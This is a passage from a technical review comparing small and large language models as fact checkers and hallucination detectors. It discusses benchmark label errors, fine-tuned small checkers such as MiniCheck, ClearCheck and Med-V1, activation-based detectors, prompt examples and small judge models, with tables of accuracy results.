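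Corrections can favor smaller models for the same reason. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. With corrected labels, the small ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabeled images rose by 6%, probably because the larger classifier had learned more of the mistakes in its training labels. So whether a correction helps large or small models depends partly on which of them learned from the flawed labels.

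### Reviewing labels on news summaries

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reviewed labels in two sets of news summaries, SummEval (1,600 summaries) and QAGS-C (235). They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to say whether each summary contained anything its article did not support, give a reason, and quote the first unsupported words.

At least one of the two models disagreed with the original label on 242 summaries in SummEval and 41 in QAGS-C. Two of the researchers reviewed the first 100 of these cases from SummEval and all 41 from QAGS-C. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 55 of 63 cases from SummEval and 15 of 21 from QAGS-C. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after the review. The revised SummEval figures assume that the 142 unreviewed cases would have turned out like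 the first 100.

| Model | QAGS-C, original labels | QAGS-C, revised | SummEval, original labels | SummEval, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% | 86.9% | 90.7% |

Both models scored higher with the corrected labels, but Gemini's lead on QAGS-C grew from 1.7 points to 6.0, while GPT-5 Mini's lead on SummEval shrank from 1.8 points to 0.3. Neither model has a published size, so these results don't directly measure the effect of size. But random label errors should shrink every gap, so correcting them should not have narrowed the gap on SummEval.

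The reviewers were also less independent than those in Nahum and colleagues' study. They saw the original label and both models' reasons before deciding. If they still disagreed after discussing a case, a majority vote settled it, and two of the five votes came from the models under test.

The review by Atasoy and colleagues also changed the labels in the opposite direction from ClearFacts. It raised the share of unsupported summaries from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval and from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C. In the AggreFact-CNN part of ClearFacts, the number of unsupported summaries fell from 47 to 21, while supported ones rose from 47 to 62.

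The two teams seem to have applied different standards. Seo and colleagues told the flagging models to accept a claim if the document strongly implied it. Atasoy and colleagues asked their models to find any unsupported words. The reviewers used their own definitions and chose "unsupported" in about three-quarters of the disputed cases. Whatever their sizes, a strict checker would score better on Atasoy and colleagues' labels, and a lenient one would score better on Seo and colleagues' labels.

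### Labels on medical claims

The medical benchmark MedFact-Bench seems to have even more doubtful labels. Jin and colleagues reviewed 200 errors by their two Med-V1 models, taking 20 errors per model from each of the five datasets. Two annotators examined the claim, the abstract, the label and the model's reasoning. They concluded that 139 were not real model failures, because the model's answer was acceptable in 127 cases and the claim was too poorly written to judge in the other 12.

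One such claim is that software exists for automated analysis of FISH images, which show where particular DNA sequences are in cells. The reference label was "support", but the abstract is about making the images, not analyzing them. In a real model error, a model accepted the claim that seizures caused by fever make epilepsy more likely, even though it had written in its reasoning that the source did not directly confirm this.

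Doubtful labels were most common in BioASQ-Fact and MedAESQA. The annotators excused 33 of 40 errors in each of these datasets, compared with 21 of 40 in SciFact. The BioASQ-Fact result supports the earlier suspicion about its labels.

The review probably overstates how many labels were wrong. The annotators accepted some "partial agreement" verdicts on claims that the source only partly supported, such as the one listing four treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder. The neutral label was right if every part of a claim needs support. But the annotators reviewed only verdicts that differed from the labels, so they could not find wrong labels that a model had matched.

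Even so, random label errors can't hide much of a difference among the large models. The Med-V1 models disagreed with the labels on about 27% of their verdicts. If 70% of those disagreements came from wrong labels, roughly a fifth of all labels would be wrong. When there are three possible labels and errors are split evenly between the two incorrect ones, the measured gap between models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 1.5e, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. Here that multiplier is about 0.7, so the 1.9-point spread among the large models would correspond to a true spread of less than three points.

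The true difference in accuracy could be larger than the measured one if the labels are wrong mainly on claims that only the best checkers judge correctly. Nobody has reviewed GPT-5's or Llama 70B's errors on MedFact-Bench in the same way, so it is not known whether the wrong labels are mainly on such claims.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) suggests that human labelers miss errors that a strong model can find. The study collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers checked the answers section by section, as did GPT-5. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of which the first annotators or GPT-5 had disagreed about. GPT-5 had flagged 592 of these sections, and the experts confirmed an error in 530 (90%). The first annotators had missed most of the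 errors the experts found.

The experts' verdicts aren't fully reliable either. The experts could read the comments from GPT-5 and the first annotators before giving a final answer, and when two experts saw the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time. GPT-5 also missed errors that the experts found in 173 sections. Still, many of GPT-5's correct flags would have counted as false alarms if judged against the first annotators' labels. If larger models find more of the errors those annotators missed than smaller models do, such labels understate the benefit of size by more than the formula predicts.

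## Fine-tuning small models to check facts

Extra training in fact checking can raise a small model's scores as much as making it twenty times larger. On biomedical claims, it raised the accuracy of two 3-billion-parameter models from about 51% to 73%, matching Llama 70B and GPT-5. The gains are largest on claims that resemble the training examples. They shrink on unfamiliar kinds of evidence, such as tables, and can disappear on a new dataset if the model has learned a quirk of the training data.

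*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on one task. Fine-tuning a model to check facts takes thousands of claims with verdicts, which are slow and expensive to collect from people. Most developers therefore use a large model to write the claims, the documents or the verdicts, and then train the small model to reproduce the verdicts. This is a form of *distillation*, in which a large "teacher" model produces training data for a small "student".

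The small model can sometimes outperform its teacher because the teacher's task is easier. A developer who deletes a crucial sentence from a document already knows that the claim has lost its support, whereas the small model has to detect this without being told.

### How MiniCheck's developers made their errors

*ANLI*, a common training set for textual entailment, pairs short passages with statements that people wrote to fool earlier models. *MiniCheck* argues that such sets are too simple, because a sentence from a language model often contains several facts, each of which may depend on more than one sentence of the source document. It uses GPT-4 to produce harder examples in two ways.

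The *claim-to-document* method starts from a claim that a person wrote. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts, and GPT-4 turns each fact into two sentences that support it only in combination. The fact that a bridge opened before a war, for example, might become one sentence dating the bridge and another dating the war. GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentences in its own words. To make an unsupported example, it writes the document again with one sentence left out. The developers also combined the facts into every possible smaller claim c′. If a fact a_i depends on the sentences s_i1 and s_i2, a document D supports c′ only under this condition:

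$$\text{supported}(D, c') \iff s_{i1} \in D \text{ and } s_{i2} \in D \text{ for every fact } a_i \text{ in } c'$$

The same claim therefore appears with documents that support it and with nearly identical ones that don't. A model can't learn the verdict from the claim's wording alone, so it has to check every fact. GPT-4 also confirmed that the remaining sentences did not support the fact.

The *document-to-claim* method starts from a real document, so the text is more like what a checker will process in use. The developers split the document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarized each part in one sentence. They then deleted one sentence at a time from each part, and GPT-4 judged which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. They also paired each summary with the other two parts, which sometimes supported it indirectly.

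Each method produced about 7,000 examples. The developers added 21,000 from ANLI and trained several small models. The best had 770 million parameters. The table gives average balanced accuracy on the original ten datasets of LLM-AggreFact in 2024, and the cost of checking the test set's roughly 13,000 claims.

| Checker | Parameters | Training examples for the task | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
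| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | None | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck | 770M | 35,000 | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Undisclosed | None | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore | 355M | 4.7 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| Flan-T5 trained on all of ANLI | 770M | 163,000 | 61.4% | $0.24 |
| T5-NLI-Mixed | 11B | 1.7 million | 61.0% | $7.39 |

MiniCheck scored within a point of GPT-4 at about one four-hundredth of the cost. GPT-4 and its price are now long out of date, but small checkers are still much cheaper than current models. *FaithLens* (2025) introduced a detector with 8 billion parameters and lists its cost as $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2.

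The bottom two rows are more relevant to the effect of size. T5-NLI-Mixed has 14 times as many parameters as MiniCheck and had nearly 50 times as many training examples, yet it scored almost 14 points lower. The Flan-T5 model trained only on ANLI has the same design and size as MiniCheck but scored about as low as T5-NLI-Mixed. When the developers removed their own examples from MiniCheck's training data, its accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9%. Removing only one of the two kinds lowered accuracy by two or three points, so either kind alone produced most of the gain.

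The developers also simply asked GPT-4 to insert errors into news summaries and trained a model on the results. This did not work nearly as well, and the model scored below chance on the claim-to-document examples, which require combining information from multiple sentences.

Three of the researchers checked 40 examples of each kind and agreed with about 80% of the training labels. Label errors at this rate do less harm in training than in a test. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, four out of five similar examples still have the right label. A consistent bias in GPT-4's labels would be worse, because the small model would learn it.

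MiniCheck and GPT-4 had similar averages but did better on different datasets. MiniCheck led by seven points on ClaimVerify, which contains sentences from answers to questions, but trailed by eight on WiCE, which contains sentences from Wikipedia.

### Claims that take several steps

A later version of MiniCheck has 7 billion parameters and was trained partly on examples generated by Llama 405B. It does very well on the kinds of claims it was designed for and poorly on some others. Seo and colleagues tested it on ClearFacts and then trained their own 8-billion-parameter checker, ClearCheck, to fix this weakness. The table gives macro F1 with the corrected labels. The prompts for the two untuned Llama models included no worked examples.

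| Checker | LLM-AggreFact datasets | CoverBench | HoVer | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untuned | 63.7 | 60.1 | 67.8 | 86.0 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 86.7 | 60.0 | 76.8 | 89.8 |
| ClearCheck 8B | 87.1 | 67.9 | 84.3 | 87.5 |
| Llama 405B, untuned | 83.7 | 77.0 | 77.6 | 93.2 |

On the LLM-AggreFact datasets, MiniCheck beat a model more than 50 times its size. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data, it did no better than the untuned Llama 8B and trailed Llama 405B, the largest Llama, by 17 points. On HoVer, where claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, it scored about the same as Llama 405B but eight points below OpenAI's o1.

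The original MiniCheck training examples may explain this. Their documents average fewer than 200 words, and the method assumes that a single document is enough to support a claim. In 2024, its developers named reasoning across several documents as a limitation. They also built LLM-AggreFact, so they may have designed the training data with similar claims in mind.

Seo and colleagues made training examples that require several documents. They used Llama 405B to extract a fact from a Wikipedia article, generate a question about it, and answer the question from another article. For example, the article on computers supplied the fact that computers can execute programs. The model then generated a question about what a computer program is and answered it from the article on computer programs. After several rounds, it wrote a claim that depended on the whole chain of facts. To make unsupported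 examples, the researchers removed some of the articles or changed a detail of the claim.

This gave them 25,200 examples, to which they added 57,000 from ANLI. Llama 405B also wrote a short answer and a reasoned answer for every example, and Llama 8B learned to produce both. If y is the verdict and r is the reasoning, training minimizes the average of two losses:

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log P(y \mid D, c) + \log P(r, y \mid D, c)\big]$$

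The first term rewards the right verdict on its own, and the second rewards the reasoning followed by the verdict. Training took about five hours on eight GPUs.

The trained model closed most of the gap with o1 on HoVer, scoring 84.3 to o1's 84.6. On CoverBench it scored eight points higher than MiniCheck but 14 points lower than o1. This difference makes sense because HoVer's claims are also chains of Wikipedia facts, while the description of the new training data doesn't suggest that it included tables.

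On CoverBench, ClearCheck scores about as well as an untuned Llama with 32 billion parameters would, given that Llama gained 3.9 points per doubling in size between 8 and 70 billion parameters. On the LLM-AggreFact datasets, it outscores every untuned Llama, including its teacher. Part of that advantage probably comes from being tuned to the right level of strictness, since Llama 405B also improves on these datasets when its prompt includes worked examples.

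Seo and colleagues trained other versions to find out which changes mattered. These are overall scores on ClearFacts.

| Training | Starting model | Verdict only | Reasoning, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Llama 8B | 81.1 | 81.7 |
| ANLI and multi-step examples (ClearCheck) | Llama 8B | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| The same, without learning to reason | Llama 8B | 80.9 | |
| The same as ClearCheck | InternLM2.5 7B | 82.8 | 81.9 |
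| MiniCheck's data | InternLM2.5 7B | 81.2 | |

Adding the multi-step examples raised the score two or three points above that of the version trained on ANLI alone, but only when the model was also trained on the written reasoning. Yet ClearCheck was equally accurate whether or not it wrote out its reasoning when checking a claim, so training on explanations seems to have improved its verdicts even when it gave none. These differences are close to the margin of error for a test of 1,590 claims, so they are suggestive at best.

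### Training a 3-billion-parameter model for medicine

Jin and colleagues trained their Med-V1 models on much more data, nearly 1.5 million synthetic examples produced from a sample of one million PubMed articles. GPT-4o-mini wrote two claims for each article, one that the article should support and one that it should refute. A search then found the ten articles most similar to each claim, so most pairs matched a claim with an article other than its source.

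That gave about 20 million pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored each one from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement) and explained its score. The researchers kept the claims whose articles received mixed scores and had Llama 70B and o3-mini score those pairs too. They used a pair only if two of the three models gave the same score and the third was no more than one point away.

Three annotators with biomedical training then judged 100 of the resulting pairs and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. The synthetic label matched that consensus exactly in 74 cases. The annotators' first answers had matched it in 54, 57 and 69, so the labels were at least as good as a single trained person's. Voting added little accuracy, since Llama 70B's labels alone matched the consensus in 73 cases. But the sample contained only pairs on which the models had largely agreed, so this test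 didn't measure how useful voting was for removing doubtful ones.

The researchers trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, to write an explanation and a score. They followed this with reinforcement learning, in which a model wrote five answers to each example and became more likely to repeat those with above-average rewards. If the model's score is ŷ and the label is y, the reward is

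$$R = 0.5 \times (2 - |\hat{y} - y|)$$

so an exact match earns 1 and the opposite extreme earns −1, the same as an answer in the wrong format. The next table gives average accuracy on MedFact-Bench after each stage.

| Model | Before training | After learning from examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.511 | 0.720 | 0.728 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.515 | 0.729 | 0.732 |

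Nearly all the improvement came from imitating the examples. The small models' final scores fall within the range of the large untuned models, 0.717 to 0.736. On MedAESQA, which contains sentences from model-written medical answers, both small models scored higher than GPT-5 (0.748 and 0.733 against 0.703).

The models did not get these scores by memorizing the benchmark. None of its claims appeared word for word in the training data. About 8% of its articles did, but leaving out the claims about those articles lowered the average scores by no more than 0.6 points.

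The benchmark probably has a ceiling, so matching GPT-5 on it is only limited evidence of the small models' ability. The match doesn't show whether they are as good as GPT-5 on claims with an error in a minor condition, where Qwen3 32B fell well behind GPT-5.4. Med-V1's genuine mistakes give some reason to doubt that they are. Of the 61 that the reviewers found in their sample, 42 were reasoning failures, in which the model described the evidence correctly but reached a verdict that didn't follow from it.

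Jin and colleagues tested the Llama version outside a benchmark, on about 57,000 statements from medical guidelines, each paired with the abstract of the article it cited. The model labeled about 5% of the statements as contradicted. Two annotators reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32. In one of these, a guideline stated that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after the operation, but the trial it cited had found no lasting benefit. The other 68 cases included model errors, unclear statements and abstracts that lacked the relevant detail. At this level of accuracy, the model's labels are useful to an editor but not reliable enough for automatic corrections.

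Neither this study nor ClearCheck's compares a small model with a large one trained on the same examples. They show that a trained small model can match an untuned large one, which is often the practical choice. They don't show that size stops mattering after training. The two nimble decision models, both specialized products, suggest that size still matters a little, since accuracy on LLM-AggreFact rose by about one point per doubling in size.

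### A thousand examples and a shortcut

In June 2026, Kumar reported that a 7-billion-parameter model could beat GPT-4o and GPT-5 on biomedical claims after training on only 1,008 examples. Kumar trained three small language models, Mistral 7B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 3B, as well as BioLinkBERT, a much smaller biomedical classifier.

Kumar used a cheap method called QLoRA. It compresses the model's original weights to four bits each and leaves them fixed. For each weight matrix W, it trains only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to the original:

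$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. Kumar set the shared dimension of A and B to 16, so for a W of that size the two together contain about 131,000. The method trained 0.58% of Mistral 7B's parameters. Training took about 35 minutes and cost 35 cents. Checking 1,000 claims with the trained model then cost three cents, compared with $1.30 for GPT-4o.

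On SciFact, Mistral reached a macro F1 of 88.4, ahead of GPT-4o at 85.6 and GPT-5 at 77.9, but the pattern is different in the scores for each label.

| Model | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Macro F1 | Average of supported and refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 86.5 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 88.4 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 87.7 | 82.3 | 85.6 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5 | 75.1 | 89.1 | 69.5 | 77.9 | 82.1 |

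Mistral's whole lead comes from its perfect score on "not enough information", which every fine-tuned model in the study also achieved. Kumar found that these scores were perfect because the models received only the sentences that SciFact's annotators had marked as evidence, and claims labeled "not enough information" had none. In the training data, the evidence was blank for all 243 of these claims and for none of the other 765. A model could get the label right every time by checking whether the evidence was blank.

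Without that label, GPT-4o led Mistral by nearly five points, and by nine points on refuted claims. Even with the label included, the two models' results did not differ significantly. Out of 450 claims, Mistral got 48 right that GPT-4o got wrong, and the reverse happened on 40. Kumar also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which makes the comparison unfavorable to it.

Giving the models the whole abstract for every claim would have removed this shortcut. HealthVer doesn't have this problem, because its undecided claims come with relevant but inconclusive evidence. Kumar trained the same models on 1,008 HealthVer examples and tested each version on both datasets. The scores below are macro F1, and the untuned models have one score per dataset.

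| Model | Trained on SciFact, tested on SciFact | Trained on SciFact, tested on HealthVer | Trained on HealthVer, tested on HealthVer | Trained on HealthVer, tested on SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.4 | 44.4 | 65.2 | 69.3 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 86.4 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.8 | 43.2 | 53.6 | 37.9 |
| BioLinkBERT | 87.5 | 31.5 | 62.4 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 85.6 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 85.6 |
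| GPT-5, untuned | 77.9 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 77.9 |

The models trained on SciFact lost about half their score or more when tested on HealthVer. BioLinkBERT chose "not enough information" for only one of the 727 claims where that was the correct label. It had learned to choose that label when the evidence was blank, but the evidence in HealthVer was never blank.

Fine-tuning on 1,008 HealthVer examples gave better results. Mistral beat GPT-4o by 12 points on HealthVer, and blank evidence did not contribute to that lead. Kumar also describes Mistral's transfer to SciFact as robust, but its score of 69.3 was 16 points below GPT-4o's, and Qwen scored only 37.9. Neither model could therefore replace GPT-4o on both datasets.

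Size seems to matter more for transfer to a new dataset than for performance on a familiar one. All the trained models scored within two points of each other on SciFact, but Mistral, the largest, did best when models trained on either dataset were tested on the other. More data could make up for smaller size only on the dataset a model was trained on. With all 10,590 HealthVer training examples, BioLinkBERT reached 81.9 on HealthVer, well above Mistral's 65.2, but it scored 60.8 on SciFact, still below Mistral. These models come from different makers, so the results are only weak evidence for an effect of size.

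The training settings could explain part of it. Kumar tried nine combinations of settings on Mistral, which scored between 74.5 and 88.4 on a validation set, and then used the best combination for the other models. Those settings may have worked poorly for Qwen.

### Checkers that read activations

Small classifiers can also check claims using a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* tested seven open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on text written by other models. Each model processed the source and the answer once. The researchers extracted 18 kinds of signal, including how much each part of the network attended to the source, and trained a classifier on them without changing the models.

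AUC on RAGTruth varied by only 2.3 points across this eighteen-fold range of sizes, although the larger reader did slightly better within the Qwen2.5 family (0.835 against 0.825) and the Gemma 2 family (0.837 against 0.814). One reason for the small differences is that every classifier also received the score of a separate hallucination detector, along with simple measures such as how many words the answer shared with the source. These inputs were much the same for every reader, so they would make the results more similar. The classifiers had also been trained on more than 10,000 examples from RAGTruth, which may have made up for weaknesses in the smaller readers.

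Size mattered more on some other tests. On ANLI, AUC rose from 0.886 with the smallest Qwen to 0.938 with the 7-billion-parameter one, which closed almost half the gap to a perfect score. On LLM-AggreFact, which the researchers kept out of training, the largest reader was the best, but its balanced accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 75.0% for the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck. The researchers attribute the lower score to document length, because they had cut their training documents to 1,200 characters and those in LLM-AggreFact average around 3,000.

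The flat result on RAGTruth therefore shows that, with enough labeled examples of one kind of text, a classifier can find useful signals of unsupported claims in even a very small model. It doesn't show that small models check facts as well as large ones. Other work suggests that such signals often fail to carry over to other data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that no method was consistently best and that detectors failed even on question-answering tasks similar to those they had trained on. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), where Gemma 2 9B read other models' text, further training on 1,000 correct examples of the same kind of text raised a simple detector's F1 from 0.75 to 0.89 with no change in model size.

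Models may also need to be a certain size to be useful. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) looked for signs of hallucination in seven models as they wrote their own answers. In models with fewer than 400 million parameters, the detectors did little better than chance. In the larger models, confidence in the output was a better indicator of hallucination than activations were. Detecting hallucination this way is harder than comparing a finished text with its source, and some of the models were old, so the same minimum may not apply to fact checking.

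It is also uncertain whether activations contain more information than a model's stated verdict. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two 27-billion-parameter models rate the factual consistency of news summaries, then compared those ratings with the ratings of simple classifiers applied to the same models' activations. Using the classifiers raised agreement with experts from 0.53 to 0.69 for Qwen 3.5 but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.56 for Gemma 3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers were also trained on 1,280 summaries with expert ratings, while the models were given none, so even Qwen's improvement may partly come from training on the experts' standards.

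## Prompt examples and longer reasoning as substitutes for size

Fine-tuning needs thousands of labeled claims. An easier way to improve a small model is to put worked examples in its prompt or let it reason at length before it answers. Examples raise the accuracy of small and large models alike, so they do little to close the overall gap between them. Longer reasoning helps very small models more reliably than larger ones, and in some tests it makes the larger ones slightly less accurate.

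### Nine worked examples

Seo and colleagues gave the same nine examples to all 12 general-purpose models they tested on ClearFacts. The claims in three examples were supported, three contradicted and three unsettled. The researchers took the examples from ANLI and from the multi-step claims they had made to train ClearCheck. Models such as Llama 405B and GPT-4o drafted the reasoning for each example, and the researchers checked and refined it.

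With examples in the prompt, overall macro F1 rose from 67.2 to 73.9 for Llama 8B, from 78.1 to 84.8 for Llama 70B, from 81.2 to 83.9 for Qwen2.5 32B and from 83.3 to 87.3 for GPT-4o. o1 had the best score, 88.7, up from 85.4. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not improve. The next table gives each score with examples and the change from zero-shot.

| Model | LLM-AggreFact datasets | Mean of the four summary sets | CoverBench | HoVer |
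|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1 (+12.4) | 69.3 (+12.8) | 63.7 (+3.6) | 70.7 (+2.9) |
| Llama 70B | 86.8 (+9.1) | 81.8 (+9.1) | 75.0 (+2.8) | 83.3 (+5.2) |
| Llama 405B | 89.1 (+5.4) | 85.7 (+5.7) | 77.3 (+0.3) | 84.3 (+6.7) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.3 (+4.5) | 77.6 (+1.2) | 73.1 (−3.2) | 81.8 (+3.0) |
| GPT-4o | 89.5 (+4.5) | 85.7 (+6.3) | 78.9 (+1.2) | 85.4 (+7.2) |
| o1 | 90.9 (+5.5) | 87.8 (+7.6) | 78.5 (−3.4) | 87.9 (+3.3) |
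| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.2 (−1.9) | 84.6 (+0.9) | 79.8 (+0.4) | 83.1 (+0.2) |

Adding examples to the prompt helped the smallest model, Llama 8B, most where it had been close to guessing. Its score rose from 50.3 to 74.4 on the one-sentence news summaries in AggreFact-XSum and from 51.3 to 74.7 on LFQA. On Reveal, where it already scored 86.0, it gained 0.3.

Prompt examples helped little on CoverBench and lowered the scores of Qwen and o1 by more than three points each. Seo and colleagues suggest that nine examples can't cover CoverBench's many formats. On SciFact, most models stayed level or got worse. Llama 405B fell from 93.2 to 89.8, GPT-4o by about four points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about eight. SciFact contributes only 89 claims, so a four-point drop amounts to three or four claims, but models that already score above 90 have little to gain from examples.

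With examples in the prompt, Llama 405B, the largest open model in the study, caught up with the closed models on the LLM-AggreFact datasets. It scored 89.1, compared with 90.9 for o1, 89.5 for GPT-4o, 88.7 for o3-mini and 88.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each score has a margin of error of about two points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best score was 88.1, achieved without examples.

### Examples or stricter instructions

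The examples may not account for all of the improvement, because the instructions changed too. The zero-shot prompt told models to accept a claim if the document strongly implied it. The prompt with examples told them to use only the document and to reject a claim if any of its information was missing from it.

Models became stricter when the prompt included examples and stricter instructions. On GrayFacts, the set of ambiguous claims, Llama 8B called about 89% of claims supported with the zero-shot prompt and about 63% with the stricter prompt. GPT-4o went from about 85% to 62%. Nobody tested the stricter instructions without the examples, so it is not known how much of the gain the instructions would have produced alone.

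The particular examples mattered little. Seo and colleagues made four more sets of examples in the same way and tested them on four models. Llama 8B scored between 73.4 and 75.1, and GPT-4o between 86.4 and 87.4. The original nine examples were therefore not a lucky choice, but scores would also be this stable if the instructions accounted for much of the models' performance.

### Whether examples close the gap between sizes

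Llama 8B and Llama 70B both gained 6.7 points overall, so the gap between them stayed at 10.9. Within ClearFacts, the gap between Llama 8B and Llama 405B shrank from 20.0 points to 13.0 on the LLM-AggreFact datasets and from 16.9 to 13.6 on CoverBench, but grew from 9.8 to 13.6 on HoVer.

Much of the narrowing on the LLM-AggreFact datasets occurred because the larger models had fewer errors left to fix. A fairer comparison is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the examples closed:

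$$r = \frac{F_{\text{examples}} - F_{\text{zero-shot}}}{100 - F_{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

This share was 34% for Llama 8B, 41% for Llama 70B and 33% for Llama 405B, with no trend by size. On HoVer, it rose with model size, from 9% to 24% to 30%. Some of the nine examples were multi-step claims like HoVer's, and the larger models seem to have learned more from them.

Examples can still let a user choose a smaller model. Llama 70B with examples outscored Llama 405B without them on the LLM-AggreFact datasets (86.8 to 83.7) and on HoVer (83.3 to 77.6). Examples improved Llama 8B on the LLM-AggreFact datasets by as much as a nearly sevenfold increase in size would, based on Llama's rate of gain between 8 and 70 billion parameters. On CoverBench and HoVer, the improvement was equivalent to slightly less than a doubling in size. These comparisons only hold if the larger model is used without examples,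 and there is usually no reason to use it that way.

### Models trained to reason

Both of these prompts already ask the model to think step by step, so none of the scores above come from models that simply answered yes or no. Seo and colleagues tested whether training a model to reason at length adds anything by comparing Llama 70B and Qwen2.5 32B with their R1 versions, which were trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In each cell below, the ordinary model's score comes first and the R1 version's second.

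| Part of ClearFacts | Llama 70B, zero-shot | Llama 70B, with examples | Qwen2.5 32B, zero-shot | Qwen2.5 32B, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact datasets | 77.7 → 81.7 | 86.8 → 87.9 | 81.8 → 84.3 | 86.3 → 88.2 |
| *Mean of the four summary sets* | 72.7 → 74.6 | 81.8 → 82.9 | 76.4 → 75.5 | 77.6 → 83.7 |
| CoverBench | 72.2 → 78.5 | 75.0 → 78.2 | 76.3 → 77.0 | 73.1 → 78.5 |
| HoVer | 78.1 → 80.4 | 83.3 → 85.3 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 81.8 → 82.5 |
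| SciFact | 93.3 → 92.2 | 93.2 → about 92 | 92.1 → 94.4 | 92.2 → about 90 |

Reasoning training helped most on CoverBench, where a checker may have to find the right cells in a table and calculate with them. There, the R1 version of Llama 70B scored slightly higher than the ordinary Llama 405B in both conditions. The gains on HoVer were small, and on SciFact some scores rose and others fell. On summaries, the R1 versions were no better than the ordinary ones without examples, within the margin of error.

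On the LLM-AggreFact datasets, reasoning training raised Llama 70B's score by four points when the prompt had no examples, but by only one point when it did. Reasoning training and prompt examples may be fixing some of the same errors. Even so, the R1 version of Qwen 32B scored 88.2 with examples, within a point of a Llama model more than twelve times its size given the same examples.

### Quick and reasoned verdicts from small judges

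None of these comparisons includes a model that answers without reasoning first. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared quick and reasoned verdicts from the same models, using 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the judges, had each answered 32,412 questions from eight datasets of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge had to label every answer correct or incorrect, and could write 10 tokens for a quick verdict or up to 8,192 for a reasoned one. Three of the models always reason, so the comparison covers the other 13.

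The Qwen3 models come in five sizes, all from one maker and generation. The overall columns weight each dataset by its number of questions, while the mathematics and general reasoning columns are each an equally weighted average of three datasets.

| Qwen3 judge | Overall, quick | Overall, reasoned | Mathematics, quick | Mathematics, reasoned | General reasoning, quick | General reasoning, reasoned |
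|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% | 75.6% | 86.7% | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| 1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 80.9% | 83.9% |
| 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% | 96.6% | 94.1% | 74.8% | 86.5% |
| 8B | 89.0% | 87.4% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| 14B | 89.5% | 87.9% | 96.4% | 93.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |

Quick verdicts improved by about 11 points per doubling of model size between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and by less than one point per doubling between 8 and 14 billion. Reasoning roughly halved the total benefit of size, from 21.6 points to 11.6, partly by raising the smallest model's score and partly by lowering the scores of the two largest.

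Laddha and colleagues conclude that whether reasoning helps depends on the kind of task, not the model's ability. Of the 13 judges, eight did better on mathematics with quick verdicts, and eight did better on general reasoning when they reasoned first. Reasoning raised Qwen3 4B's score from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, but lowered it from 97.7% to 91.6% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems. They suggest that a judge that reasons about a mathematics answer can follow the student's plausible steps to the same wrong result.

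In the Qwen3 results, however, size also mattered. Reasoning helped the two smallest models on mathematics too, by 11 points at 0.6 billion parameters and by more than two points at 1.7 billion. On general reasoning, it made almost no difference for the two largest models.

Combining small judges did not make up for their size either. The best panel of three, deciding by majority vote, reached 89.61% accuracy, only slightly above the 89.55% of the best single judge, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. When three judges debated their verdicts, accuracy fell below that of the most accurate of the three.

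### Comparing answers is not checking facts

These results are weak evidence about fact checking because the judge's prompt included the correct answer. The judge's task was to compare the student's final answer with that reference and ignore the student's reasoning. This requires checking whether two numbers, formulas or letters match, not determining whether the answer is true or finding support for it in a document. A 4-billion-parameter model can probably do this nearly as well as a 14-billion-parameter one, even if it is a much worse fact checker.

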